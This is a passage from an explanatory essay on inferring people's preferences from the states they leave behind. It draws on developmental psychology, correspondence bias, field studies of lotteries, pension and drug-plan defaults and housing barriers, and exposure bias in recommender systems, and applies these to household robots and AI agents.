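Participants in the crumb experiments knew that someone had been in the room, but an observer usually has to notice that first, and order is one clue. *Traces of Our Past* (Jara-Ettinger and Schachner, 2024) reviews research showing that people associate creating order with agents from infancy. In work by Ma and Xu, described in Ryerson University's *Informal statistical inference*, babies too young to talk expected a regular pattern to come from an intentional agent but not from an inanimate object.

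One objection is that order can arise without a person arranging anything, as it does in anthills and in salt crystals, which are more regular than any bookshelf. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner acknowledge that people see agents too readily, citing the belief that a designer must have made the natural world.

But in experiments that the review describes, participants stopped inferring an agent from order when a natural force such as gravity could have produced it, and in some cases the inference reversed. This makes sense given the background rate. Sand in a jar settles flat by itself, so a flat surface is no evidence that anyone has been there. A hollow in the middle suggests that someone disturbed it. The salt crystal misleads only an observer who doesn't know that salt forms cubes naturally.

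The anthill raises a different problem. Ants are agents, so the anthill's order is evidence that agents built it. The mistake would be to credit the householder with it, just as it would be wrong to credit them with a house of cards that a flatmate built.

Small mistakes are also a clue that a person made or arranged something. People asked to search for block towers found slightly crooked ones faster than perfectly aligned ones, and people tend to think flawless objects came from a factory. A robot might use this clue to tell a row of books that Alice straightened by hand from the perfectly parallel stripes a robot vacuum left on her carpet.

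People also recognise traces that nobody wanted for their own sake. Young children who see a dresser with some drawers open can infer whether someone was searching for something and how well that person knew where it was. A robot that assumed Alice had left her dresser the way she wanted it would leave the drawers open.

Jara-Ettinger and Schachner note that people seeing a messy room may conclude that its occupant is disorganised without picturing anything the occupant did. This shortcut gives the wrong answer for someone whose room is messy because he works all week. Observers would have to think about how the mess came about before they could consider his job as the cause.

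### What children make of a limited choice

Experiments on constraints usually show people a choice rather than the state it left behind. In *Young children use statistical sampling to infer the preferences of others* (Kushnir, Xu and Wellman, 2010), three- and four-year-olds watched a puppet called Squirrel take five toys of one kind, such as red discs, out of a box. The experimenter then put out three toys, including one of that kind, and asked the child to pick the one Squirrel liked. Each child did this twice, with different toys.

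| Share of the box made up of the toy Squirrel took | Times children picked that toy, out of 2 | Chance of taking five in a row at random |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.96 | Certain |
| 50% | 1.29 | About 1 in 32 |
| 18% | 1.67 | About 1 in 5,300 |

The last column shows the background rate for each result, assuming a large box. Squirrel did the same thing each time, so the children must have considered what else was in the box. Toddlers of 18 to 24 months also took the contents into account, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Preschoolers Use Statistics to Understand Others*. After watching an adult play happily with five toys of one kind, they concluded that she preferred that kind only if it had been scarce in the box.

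Children do not always reason this well about proportions. In *Do infants and preschoolers quantify probabilities based on proportions?*, neither 12-month-olds nor three- and four-year-olds did better than chance at choosing the random draw more likely to give them the object they wanted. But that test required children to predict a draw, and they may find it easier to notice that a person's choices don't look random.

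In *The Child as Econometrician*, Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014) found that a standard economic model of choice, with the same exponential rule as the Boltzmann-rational model, predicted the children's answers well. Its predictions differed from their answers mainly when the box held only one kind of toy. Under the model, such a choice is uninformative, but children picked Squirrel's toy somewhat more often than predicted. The difference from guessing was not statistically reliable, but Lucas and colleagues offer a sensible explanation, which is that Squirrel could have left the toys in the box. When they added this option to the model, its predictions came closer to the children's answers.

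The same reasoning applies to the shopper who noticed only one packet of peanuts. Buying it is no evidence of which brand the shopper prefers, but it is some evidence that the shopper preferred buying peanuts to going without. Lucas and colleagues predict that children's slight bias would disappear if Squirrel clearly had to take something.

Pesowski, Denison and Friedman (2016), in *Young children infer preferences from a single action*, compared different kinds of constraint. In a story, someone took a worse toy when there was a better one. Three- and four-year-olds inferred that the person preferred the worse toy. Children aged five and over were less likely to infer this if something physical had prevented the person from taking the better one.

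Results for other constraints were more mixed. Five- and six-year-olds made allowances when the better toy belonged to somebody else, but had trouble seeing why it mattered whether the person knew about the better toy. Adults made allowances for ignorance but not for ownership, so they may misjudge preferences in shared homes. If Alice fries her eggs in a scratched pan because the good one is Bob's, adults may conclude that she likes the scratched pan.

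### Essays written to order

Adults often fail to allow fully for constraints, even ones they understand. In *The Attribution of Attitudes*, Jones and Harris (1967) gave 51 students a short exam answer about Fidel Castro's Cuba and asked them to estimate the writer's own opinion. Some students were told that the writer had been free to take either side, and others that the exam question had required a defence or a criticism of Castro. On a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for him), students rated the writers who had to defend him at 44 and those who had to criticise him at 23, even though an answer written to order should reveal little about its writer's opinion.

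Jones and Harris repeated the experiment with a speech for a debating team, then with tape-recorded speeches on racial segregation. The table gives the difference between the average views that people attributed to speakers on opposite sides. (The segregation scale ran from 15 to 105.)

| Speech or essay | Difference if the speaker chose the side | Difference if someone else assigned it | Share remaining |
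|---|---|---|---|
| Castro, exam answer | 42 | 21 | 50% |
| Castro, debating speech | 35 | 18 | 51% |
| Segregation, northern speaker | 52 | 30 | 57% |
| Segregation, southern speaker | 52 | 25 | 49% |

Taking away the speaker's choice roughly halved the difference, so on average people allowed for the constraint, but only partly. Psychologists call this tendency to explain behaviour by the person rather than the situation *correspondence bias*.

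Readers' guesses varied widely around the averages, most of all for the students who had to defend Castro, an unpopular position on campus at the time. Some readers seem to have ignored the essay because it was assigned, while others took it at face value. Readers also tended to guess that the writer's views were close to their own, though these correlations come from groups of ten readers or fewer. The correlation disappeared in one group that had first had to write a pro-Castro speech themselves. But writing to order did not make these readers discount an assigned speech any more than others did.

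Correspondence bias has held up better than many findings of its era. In *Many Labs 2*, Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) repeated 28 psychology experiments around the world and reproduced only about half of the results. Medical Xpress (2018) reported that correspondence bias was among those that replicated reliably, and that the typical finding was tested on about 7,000 people. Incheol Choi and Richard Nisbett found in 1998 that Koreans also showed the bias, although they corrected for it more than Americans did when the experiment made the constraint vivid.

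It may not always be a mistake. In the debating experiment, readers rated the speaker's freedom in the pro-Castro case at about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom, so they don't seem to have thought that a speaker who hated the assigned position could easily have refused. But Drew Walker, Kevin Smith and Edward Vul argued in 2015 that some bias is rational if the observer doesn't know how strong the pressure was. The formula for doubtful control gives an idea of how much bias is rational. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the writer could have picked a side. Students who have no choice write what the question demands, so the background rate is close to one. With the same 0.9 and 0.1 as for Alice's blind, the likelihood ratio is only 1.2, which would barely change a rational reader's mind.

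The quality of an essay may be better evidence of the writer's views than the side it takes. A person told what to argue still decides how to argue it, and a believer may know more arguments and make them with more conviction. Readers in the debating experiment took this into account. They judged a speaker who gave a balanced speech to be more favourable to Castro if the orders had been to criticise him than if they had been to defend him. For the segregation speeches, Jones and Harris supplied the speakers with a list of ready-made arguments, so that knowing some would be less revealing. About half the difference remained. They concluded that people give behaviour more weight than a rational analysis would, though they expected the effect to vanish if a speaker only read out somebody else's text.

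People also control only part of how their rooms look. A tenant who can't choose the colour of the walls can still choose whether to hang pictures, so the pictures are better evidence of the tenant's taste than the paint.

People similarly misjudge groups. In 1985, Scott Allison and David Messick showed that people assume a group's members hold the views its decision implies, largely regardless of the voting rule. They named this the *group attribution error*. Suppose 57 of 100 households in a building vote to ban bicycles from the hall. The ban passes if it needs a simple majority and fails if it needs two-thirds. An observer who judges the residents by the outcome will think they object to bicycles in the first case but not in the second, even though the votes were the same. The state of the hall is a group outcome of this kind, and so is the 20-degree setting of Alice and Bob's thermostat.

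### Constraints that people stop noticing

Oddly, five-year-olds allow for a shelf being out of reach, while university students make only half the allowance for an exam question. Amemiya, Heyman and Walker (2024) suggest in *How barriers become invisible* that this is because laboratory constraints come and go between scenes, while those in ordinary life tend to stay the same, so people stop noticing them.

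Amemiya and colleagues tested 133 children aged 5 to 12. A teacher told each of three girls in turn to pick one of two toys. For some children, all three girls were too short to reach the second toy on its shelf. For others, the first two girls could reach both toys and only the third, Cody, could not. After Cody took the toy she could reach, the children had to say whether she liked it more than the other one, and why. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if the child declined to infer a preference and mentioned the shelf.

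Among children who saw one short girl after another, 38% answered correctly about the first girl, but only 11% did about Cody. Among the five- to eight-year-olds, the figure fell from 24% to zero. Inattention doesn't explain the drop, because children who first saw two girls with a free choice did much better on Cody. On 99% of trials, children correctly said what each girl could reach or which toys were there, so they knew about the constraint but didn't use it.

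By the third story, some children said that Cody could have asked the teacher for help if she had really wanted the other toy. A toy on a high shelf is hard but not impossible to get, so not asking is weak evidence that she didn't care much about it. But it doesn't show that she prefers the toy she took, because she may like both equally and have taken the easier one to get.

Other children saw stories with only one toy on the shelf. This should have been the easiest case, but only 27% answered correctly about the first girl, and the same percentage did about Cody. This result also counts somewhat against the prediction of Lucas and colleagues, since the teacher had insisted that each girl take something. However, the two studies are not directly comparable, because Kushnir and colleagues asked children to pick a toy for Squirrel, while Amemiya and colleagues required them to explain themselves,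 which is harder.

Expectations matter as well as familiarity. In *Stereotypes Decrease Children's Tendency to Acknowledge Constraints on Choice*, a study of 246 children aged five to ten, most ignored the lack of alternatives when the choice fitted a stereotype, such as a girl playing with a doll. This may partly reflect what the children already believed. A child who thinks that all girls like dolls will say that this one does, whether or not she had a choice. The girl's lack of choice is a reason not to become more confident of that belief, but it is no reason to abandon it.

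Observers seem to make the most allowance for physical, visible constraints that they can compare with a case where the person was free. Most constraints in a home, such as a lease, a tight budget or a flatmate's habits, can't be seen in the room and may stay the same for years, often with no freer period to compare with.

Comparing contrasting cases helped the children. It also helps a robot learn what each flatmate wants from a shared thermostat, once the robot has seen each of them home alone.

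### What the participants already knew

Participants in all the experiments on constraints had information that a visitor to a real home would lack. The children heard that Cody couldn't reach the tall shelf, and the students read the exam question, but they still had difficulty using what they knew. A visitor to Alice's flat would first have to suspect that there was a lease and then guess what it said, so the laboratory results may well overestimate how much people allow for constraints in practice.

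The experiments with crumbs and blocks did require participants to work backwards from a scene, but the person in the scene was always pursuing a goal from a short list and had nobody else's rules to follow. None of the studies asked participants to infer someone's wishes from a room without knowing what that person had been able to change.

This also affects how far people can serve as a standard for machines. Chandra and colleagues built their model to reproduce human intuitions, which is reasonable for a theory of psychology. But a household robot trained to agree with human judges would probably learn to adjust only half as much as it should for the fact that an essay was assigned, and not at all for the fact that a pan belongs to Bob. To check whether people or robots are right, researchers need cases where they know what decided the outcome, such as a lottery.

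## Field studies of states set by chance, defaults and barriers

India allocates some company shares by lottery. When a company first sells shares to the public, small investors sometimes ask for so many that dividing the shares in proportion to their requests would leave each person with less than the legal minimum. A draw then decides who gets the minimum and who gets nothing. When Barak Valley Cements sold shares in 2007, demand was nearly 38 times supply, and someone who applied for the minimum of 150 shares had a 2.7% chance of getting them.

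Economists have also studied pensions, insurance plans, neighbourhoods and family budgets in cases where they knew what had produced the state they observed. These studies test the optimisation assumption on real people, though none involved the state of a room.

### Shares won in a draw

In *Endowment Effects in the Field*, Anagol, Balasubramaniam and Ramadorai (2017) followed about 1.56 million applicants in 54 Indian share offerings where a lottery decided who received shares. Winners received shares worth $150 on average at the offer price, and losers got their money back. Since only luck separated the two groups, they should have wanted the shares equally. Once trading began, winners could sell and losers could buy at the same market price, so if people hold what they want, the two groups should soon have been equally likely to hold the shares.

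At the end of the first month, 62.4% of winners and 1% of losers held the shares. After six months the figures were 46.6% and 1.6%, and after two years the gap was still about 36 percentage points.

An observer who saw only the accounts and assumed that people hold what they want would conclude that most winners like this share and almost no losers do. But the draw was random, and 1% of losers held the share, so about 1% of winners would have held it if they had lost. Of every 100 winners, 62.4 kept their shares, and at least 61.4 of those would not have held them if they had lost. That is 98% of the winners the observer would take to like the share.

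Trading costs can't explain much of this, since commission and tax came to less than a quarter of one percent, or about 50 cents on the average winner's holding. Inattention is a better explanation, but Anagol and colleagues found that even among people who made more than 30 trades a month, winners were about 30 percentage points more likely than losers to hold the shares. Winners also bought additional shares more often than losers bought any, which is hard to explain by inattention.

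These findings resemble the *endowment effect*, in which owning something makes people value it more. Experience narrowed the gap but did not close it. Among investors who had received shares in more than 30 earlier offerings, winners still held 27% of their allotment at the end of the month, while losers held 7% of what they would have been allotted.

About 30% of winners had sold by the end of the first day. An observer can infer the sellers' preferences more confidently, because they changed what the draw had given them.

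### Drug plans assigned at random

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, provides drug cover through private insurers. When people on low incomes join at 65, the programme randomly assigns each of them one of the plans they can get for free. They can choose a different plan beforehand or switch in any later month. For this group, the plans differ mainly in which drugs they cover.

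*The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects* (Brot-Goldberg, Layton and colleagues, 2023) found that 84% of new members started in the plan the programme had picked. Five years later, only 45% had ever made their own choice.

Our observer would take it that 84% of new members preferred the plan they were in. Most people had at least five free plans available, and with five plans a random pick matches someone's favourite one time in five. At most 20% of members can therefore have stayed because the programme happened to pick their favourite, so at least 64 of the 84 were in a plan that was not. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues give the general rule. If a share R of people opt out and there are N plans, the share who follow the default without preferring it is at least

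1 − R − 1/N

After five years, with R at 0.45 and five plans, this is still 35%. The rule assumes that everyone has a favourite plan. If every plan covers someone's drugs, they have no reason to switch and make no mistake by staying, but an observer would still be wrong to infer that they prefer their plan to the others.

The researchers could test whether people stay in their plans because changing is a burden, as a defender of the optimisation assumption could argue. If a plan's price rises above the government subsidy, the programme moves the people it had put there to another random plan unless they object. Someone who found changing plans burdensome would object and pay the difference, which could be as little as $2 a month. About 97% of people whose plan's price went just above the subsidy changed plans, nearly all of them because the programme moved them, compared with fewer than 1%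 of those whose plan's price stayed just below it.

Switching plans reduced drug spending. People whose plan went above the limit spent 6.4% less afterwards, and those whom the programme moved to one of the worst-fitting plans spent 12.6% less. Yet people with the worst fit were only 2.3 percentage points more likely to choose for themselves than people with the best fit.

This removes a natural defence of the observer's reasoning, that people would have left a plan that was bad for them. Suppose that 4% of people with a good plan leave and 6.3% of people with a bad one do. The probability of staying is then 96% with a good plan and 93.7% with a bad one, a likelihood ratio of 1.02, so the observer learns almost nothing from seeing someone stay.

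### Pension savings that the employer set

Many American employers offer a pension account called a 401(k), to which staff contribute part of their pay. Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large health care and insurance company that changed how employees joined its plan. Until April 1998, employees had to sign up. After that, the company enrolled new employees automatically, put 3% of their pay into the account and invested it all in a money market fund, a very cautious choice. Employees could change the contribution or the investment, or leave the plan.

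Among employees with 3 to 15 months at the company, 37% of those who had to sign up for the savings plan were members, compared with 86% of those enrolled automatically. Of all the employees enrolled automatically, 61% were saving at the company's default rate of 3% in the default fund, a combination that only 1% of earlier employees had chosen.

An observer who saw one of these accounts would infer that its owner is careful and doesn't want to save much. As with the shares, the comparison group shows that about 60 of the 61 had such accounts because of the default, so the inference would again be wrong about 98% of the time.

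The default also drew in people who would have saved more. Madrian and Shea calculate that if it had only added people who would otherwise have saved nothing, 52.9% of the new employees would have been contributing 3%. The actual figure was 65.1%, which suggests that about one employee in eight would have chosen a different rate if the company had not suggested one. Madrian and Shea think some employees took the default as advice. In that case, the state partly reflects a preference for doing what the company recommends.

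The observer would be wrong mainly about lower-paid employees. Of employees earning under $20,000, 74% were on the full default, compared with 30% of those earning $70,000 to $79,000. Because the share on the default varies with pay, an agent that assumed the same share for everybody would infer too much from the accounts of the lowest paid.

### How long a default lasts

If people slowly correct the effects of a default, an old state should be better evidence of their wishes than a new one. Choukhmane (2025), in *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, gives some support to this with pension data from more than 100 American plans and a British panel. Automatic enrolment raised savings substantially after 12 months, as earlier studies had found, but by 36 months the average gain was modest.

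*Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. It compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. The usual method of projecting from the first year estimated that the policies raised savings by 2.6% of income on average, but the estimate fell to 0.6% when the researchers accounted for what happened later.

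Part of the difference came from people acting on their own wishes. Employees who had to sign up increased their contributions faster than those enrolled automatically, so the two groups grew more alike. Across 21 firms, only 43% of people accepted the first yearly increase and 29% accepted the third.

But some of the shrinkage had little to do with preferences about saving. Many employees left before they were entitled to keep all of their employer's contributions. People who changed jobs took out 42% of the money in their accounts as cash, and it is hard to say whether they wanted to spend it or found cashing out easier than moving the money to another pension. An observer who waited a few years would make fewer mistakes about enrolment but would still have to explain why people changed jobs.

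The drug plans show no similar correction. About 99% of the people who let the programme move them to a new plan were still in it two years later, so time leads to correction only if something prompts people to reconsider.

A badly chosen default can be one such prompt. Laibson, Madrian, Choi and colleagues studied a pension plan with an unusually high default contribution of 12% of income. After a year, 25% of employees were still on it, compared with about half in plans with lower defaults. It isn't obvious why people left a poorly fitting default here but stayed in poorly fitting drug plans, where they also felt the effects quickly. Perhaps someone who finds 12% too much knows to lower it, while someone whose drug isn't covered has to compare several plans.

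### Families who lived where they could find a flat

Many low-income families in the United States live in neighbourhoods where children have poor prospects, even when better neighbourhoods nearby have similar rents. They may prefer to be near relatives or work, or something may be keeping them out of the better neighbourhoods. In *Creating Moves to Opportunity*, Bergman, Chetty and colleagues (2024) tested these explanations with 712 families in and around Seattle receiving housing vouchers, a government contribution to their rent.

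In the first of two trials, randomly chosen families got help finding a home in a "high-opportunity" neighbourhood, one where children from poor families had gone on to earn relatively well. Staff spent about six hours with each family, preparing applications, finding flats and talking to landlords, and gave some families money for deposits. Everyone's voucher was worth the same and could be used anywhere in the area.

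Among families who got help with their search, 53.2% moved to a high-opportunity area, compared with 15.4% of families who got no help. This implies that at least about 45% of the unhelped families who did not move to such an area would have done so with help (37.8 of 84.6 percentage points). An observer who assumed free choice would instead conclude that all of these families preferred to live elsewhere.

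An observer who also accounted for money and information would still have misjudged the families' preferences. In the second trial, some families received information about the areas and money towards the move, but no help with searching. This raised the rate of moves to those areas by 8.9 percentage points, which could have been chance. The full programme raised it by 40.8 points. In interviews, families described having little time to search and having given up on such areas after many failed attempts. These barriers don't appear in a list of rents, so an agent would need to know a good deal about a family's life to model them.

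Of the families who had help, 46.8% still did not move to a high-opportunity area. The study can't separate those who preferred somewhere else from those who needed more help than they got, so we can't assume they were all content with where they lived.

The experiment also has a weakness as a test of preferences. The staff helped only with moves to high-opportunity areas, so a family with no preference would have gone where the help was. Bergman and colleagues report that three years later, 58.6% of the families offered help lived in such areas, compared with 22.4% of the others. This is consistent with the families liking those areas, but given the findings on shares and drug plans, staying put is weak evidence of that. In the researchers' survey, which is more direct evidence, 64.2% of the families offered help said they were very satisfied with their new neighbourhood, compared with 45.5%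 of the others.

### Whose money bought the clothes

Until the late 1970s, much of the British government's support for families with children was a tax allowance that increased the father's take-home pay. A new child benefit then went to the mother instead. *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?* (Lundberg, Pollak and Wales, 1997) used a national survey of family spending to test whether this change affected what families bought.

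If each couple acted as one person with one set of wishes, only their total income would matter, and the change should have made no difference. But families began to spend more on women's and children's clothing relative to men's. Couples without children, who received no benefit, showed no similar shift, so a general change in fashion probably doesn't explain the result.

The compromise formula for Alice and Bob's thermostat also shows how an observer would misread a family's wardrobe. Suppose the mother would spend £60 of every £100 of the clothing budget on the children and the father would spend £40. With an equal say, they spend £50. If the benefit raises her say to 70%, they spend £54. An observer who assumed a single set of household preferences would conclude that the family now cared more about children's clothes, even though neither parent's preferences had changed. Before the reform,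 the same observer would have underestimated the mother's preferred spending by £10.

The payment's name may have had some effect, since people might feel that money called child benefit should be spent on children, but that would not explain the extra spending on women's clothing. The pattern also matters for benefit design. As *Gender inequality in expenditure Great Britain 1978 to 2019* (2025) explains, if parents spend child benefit on their children, methods that assume equal sharing will underestimate how much the children gain.

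### Homes that lack a grab rail

For household robots, the most direct measure comes from asking people what their homes lack. The government's English Housing Survey for 2019–20 estimated that about 1.9 million households in England included someone whose disability or illness required adaptations, such as grab rails or a ramp. Roughly half of those households did not have all the adaptations they needed.

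A robot that assumed people had already adapted their homes to their needs would be wrong about only around 4% of England's nearly 24 million households, but those would include about half of all the households that needed adaptations. The robot would look reliable in a test on typical homes and fail in the ones where a missing rail could lead to a fall. The earlier example of the heavy pans on the high shelf involved the same mistake.

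The survey relied on people's own accounts of what they needed, so its estimate of need is probably too low. People can get so used to a difficult bathroom that they no longer think of it as difficult.

### When staying put is reasonable

Economists who defend people's choices would object that much of this inertia is sensible, because changing a pension takes an evening and some tedious reading. Choukhmane finds that a switching cost of about $250 could explain the pattern in his data, and a person who would gain less than that by switching is right to leave the pension alone.

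The observer would then be wrong about what the person likes but right that the person had no good reason to act. As with Bob's messy room, the untouched pension shows only that switching was worth less than $250 to its owner. That isn't enough to decide whether an agent that could fill in the forms in a minute should do so.

Switching costs explain people's drug plan choices much less well. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues calculated that, for switching costs to explain those choices, about 3% of people would have to face none, 4% up to $1,040, and 92% more than $1,040. They call this implausible, and they checked it against people whose plans closed, some of them more than once. If fixed costs kept people passive, only about 4% should have chosen for themselves on some occasions and not on others, but 26.5% did. They conclude that people mostly act when something draws their attention, regardless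 of how much they stand to gain.

In *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018) randomly varied whether employees in Afghanistan were enrolled in a savings scheme by default. Default enrolment raised participation by 40 percentage points. The researchers attribute this mainly to employees giving too much weight to the present and to the mental effort of thinking through the options.

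What an agent should do depends on why an account was left untouched. Its owner may have weighed up a change and rejected it, may keep meaning to make it, or may have forgotten the account exists. Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015) show in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans* that the best default for employees depends on which of these explanations is true.

Attachment is a different kind of reply. If winning a share makes someone value it more, the winner may now truly want to keep it, although chance put it there. An agent that left the share alone would be doing the right thing for the wrong reason. (Whether an agent should respect a preference that circumstances have produced is a separate question.)

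The mistake would show up when the agent applied its inference to a different situation. Suppose Alice won a mug in a raffle and has become attached to it. A robot that keeps the mug safe serves her well, but one that infers she likes that kind of mug and buys her five more has misread her.

### People whom the default does not sway

Defaults don't hide the preferences of people who would choose the same option whichever one was the default. In *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (2020), Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck worked out how to learn from these people's choices.

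Nobody sees the same new employee under both defaults, but comparing two similar groups is enough. At the company Madrian and Shea studied, 37% of employees joined the pension when they had to sign up, presumably because they wanted it. When the company enrolled people automatically, 14% opted out, presumably because they didn't want it. If the two groups are alike, 51% of employees would make the same choice under either default, and 73% of those (37 of 51) want the pension.

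The calculation assumes that the default doesn't change what people want, and that people who make the same choice under either default are choosing what they prefer. It also assumes that nobody would sign up if they weren't enrolled automatically but opt out if they were.

The other 49% go along with whatever the company sets, and their choices don't show what they want. If none of them want the pension, 37% of all employees want it, and if all of them do, 86% want it. To narrow this range, Goldin and Reck suggest comparing people who are alike in other ways. Madrian and Shea's figures for the pay groups with the lowest and highest membership show why this matters:

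| Employees | Joined when they had to sign up | Stayed when enrolled automatically | Same choice either way | Share of those who want the pension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37% | 86% | 51% | 73% |
| Pay group with lowest membership | 13% | 80% | 33% | 39% |
| Pay group with highest membership | 68% | 95% | 73% | 93% |

The default sways two-thirds of the first pay group and about a quarter of the second, so better-paid people are overrepresented among those whose preferences we can see. In a company with equal numbers from these two groups, 76% of the employees with consistent choices would want the pension. If the swayed employees in each pay group want the same things as the consistent ones, 66% of all employees would want it. That assumption may be false, since people who never look at their pension may differ from colleagues on the same pay who do.

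An agent could use the same method for software settings. Suppose one version of a program keeps new files private, and 20% of users turn sharing on. Another version shares them, and 10% of users turn sharing off. Of the users who would choose the same setting in either version, two-thirds want sharing. If the agent finds a shared file in the first version, it can be fairly sure that the owner meant to share it. In the second version, 90% of users have sharing on, but only 20 in every 90 of them would have turned it on themselves. The agent therefore has to know which version the user started with, and it can't tell that from the setting alone.

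The method suits defaults but not barriers. Help with searching changes what a family can actually do, so the Seattle families who had it were choosing from better options, and their choices deserve more weight. Applying the method to these families would mean treating the six hours of help as if it were only a change of default. The 15.4% who moved without help and the 46.8% who did not move even with it would count as the consistent families, and only a quarter of those consistent families would appear to have wanted a high-opportunity area.

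### From pensions to rooms and files

In all these studies, preferences are easiest to infer for people who moved away from what chance or an institution had given them. An observer learns little about the preferences of someone who is still where another party put them, even after years and with a good deal of money at stake.

Economists chose these settings because a lottery, a default or a barrier was clearly at work. The studies therefore show how badly the optimisation assumption can fail, but not how often it fails in an ordinary home. Pensions and drug plans are also unusually easy to neglect, because they are complicated and people can go for months without thinking about them. A chair that blocks a doorway is in the way every day and takes five seconds to move. People's chairs probably match their preferences much better than their pensions do, though nobody appears to have measured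 this.

Many things in a home are more like default pensions, which people tend to leave alone, than chairs, which they readily move. The heating timer may still have the installer's settings, and the boxes in the loft may be where the removal men left them. If Alice last opened one of those boxes nine years ago, a robot has little reason to think she wants it either kept there or removed.

Files are probably weaker evidence of a person's preferences than rooms are, because software arranges so many of them. Four hundred documents in a downloads folder mostly show where the browser saves files. A folder called "Tax" with a subfolder for every year is much better evidence, since few programs would create one unasked. An agent tidying the disk could reasonably move the downloads if it kept a record of where they had been, but it should leave the tax folder alone.

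The endowment effect probably carries over to homes most easily, because psychologists first studied it with objects like mugs and pens. In a typical experiment, people are randomly given a mug or a pen, and they then trade less often than their preferences alone would predict. A robot clearing out a cupboard should therefore expect the owner to object to losing things they would never have bought.

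## Deployed systems that learn from what users left behind

Recommender systems choose which videos, songs or products to show users, based largely on what each user clicked before. Users chose those clicks, but only from the options the system showed them. Coding agents make similar inferences from codebases, learning thermostats from dial settings, and personal assistants from inboxes, all of which also contain a good deal that the user never chose.

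### Clicks on what the site happened to show

Suppose a site has 500 cookery videos and 500 travel videos, and over a year it shows Alice 400 of the cookery videos and 50 of the travel ones. She clicks on 120 cookery videos and 30 travel videos. She probably prefers travel, because she clicked on 60% of the travel videos she saw and only 30% of the cookery videos. Counting only her clicks would suggest that she prefers cookery by four to one.

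*Exposure bias* is the error of treating things a user never saw as things the user didn't want. *Debiasing Sequential Recommendation with Time-aware Inverse Propensity Scoring* (Huang, Long and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from *selection bias*, the error of treating whatever a user saw and didn't click as something the user disliked. The user may have ignored a video because of where it appeared on the page. Many systems learn only from clicks, with no record of what the site displayed, and Huang and colleagues warn that clicks alone can't reliably show whether a user didn't want something or never saw it.

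The standard remedy is *inverse propensity weighting*, an established method in survey statistics that Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, applied to recommender systems. The *propensity* is the probability that the system gets to observe a person's reaction to an item. The method divides each observed reaction by its propensity:

estimated average reaction = (1 / number of items) × the sum of (reaction / propensity) over the observed items

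In Alice's case, a click counts as 1 and anything else as 0. If the site shows her each cookery video with probability 0.8, her 120 clicks count as 150, or 30% of the 500 videos. If it shows her each travel video with probability 0.1, her 30 clicks count as 300, or 60%. Each travel click counts ten times because Alice saw only about one travel video in ten.

The method requires only a description of how the site behaves, not a theory of how Alice makes decisions. A company can look up the site's behavior if it has kept the records, but nobody has a record of the probability that Alice's landlord would offer her green walls.

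Schnabel and colleagues tested the method on more than 300,000 ratings of songs that Yahoo users had picked for themselves. People seldom rate songs they expect to dislike, so here the users themselves caused the bias. The researchers used the method to predict the ratings that 5,400 users gave to ten randomly chosen songs each. Weighting reduced the average squared error from 1.891 to 0.989, but they needed a small sample of the random ratings to estimate the propensities. In a second test, on ratings of coats in an online shop, they estimated the propensities without such a sample, and the error fell only from 1.202 to 1.093.

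*Improving Sequential Recommenders through Counterfactual Augmentation of System Exposure* (2025) trained several methods on videos that a platform's system had selected, then tested them on videos it had shown at random. With inverse propensity weighting, the top 20 suggestions included 0.40% of the videos that people wanted, compared with 0.50% and 0.52% for two ordinary methods. These scores are too low for their order to mean much, but weighting clearly didn't produce an improvement like the one on the Yahoo songs. The paper's own method, which trains a simulated user to predict how people would react to videos they haven't seen, reached 2.3%.

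*When Category Means Move* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used data from the same platform to compare the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos under two conditions. People watched 34% of a video on average when the normal feed picked it, and 13% when the platform inserted it at random. The feed matches videos to people who will like them, so its records overstate how much people in general would like them. Zhang and colleagues caution that differences in timing and position may explain part of the gap. The order of the categories, from most to least watched, changed much less between the two conditions.

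Developers also use these records to decide which recommender is best. Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026), in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, checked this practice against much fuller records of what people wanted. For films, the ordinary and fuller records favored the same recommender in at most about 72% of pairs. For short videos, where 1,411 people had seen nearly all of 3,327 videos, they did so in only about 20% to 42% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance. The low agreement may be partly due to the short-video data, which record viewing time instead of ratings and don't preserve viewing order.

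### When the probability is zero

Suppose the site also has 500 gardening videos and never shows Alice any of them. With no gardening clicks to weight, the formula estimates her interest in gardening as zero whether she loves it or hates it. Schnabel and colleagues therefore require every propensity to be above zero.

Commercial systems often have no records of some of the choices a new system would make. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) explains that many large systems rank items by a fixed rule because trying out alternatives is inefficient and risky. In the paper's example, three items can appear in six different orders, but the old system always uses the same one. A developer wants to evaluate a new system that would use that order 10% of the time. The weighted estimate includes only that 10% and assigns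 zero value to the other 90%.

Tanaka and colleagues avoid this problem by using the randomness in people's behaviour. Even when the list never changes, some people scroll to the bottom and click on the last item, so one can weight by the probability of a click. This helps with items low on the list, but not with items that never appear on it.

Very small probabilities give single clicks very large weights. If the site shows each gardening video with probability 0.001, one click counts as 1,000 clicks, although there are only 500 gardening videos. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues where users rarely saw some of the content, weighting by the true probabilities gave an average error of 0.052. A simpler correction, which compares each reaction with the user's own average, had an error of 0.021. The error from weighting fell by about half when each simulated user saw 300 videos instead of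 60. More data would not help if the probability were zero, just as more photographs of Alice's flat would not show whether she wanted a cat.

A video site can solve the problem by occasionally showing people videos at random, though they will watch less of them. But Alice would probably soon stop using a robot that occasionally rearranged the kitchen at random to see what she put back.

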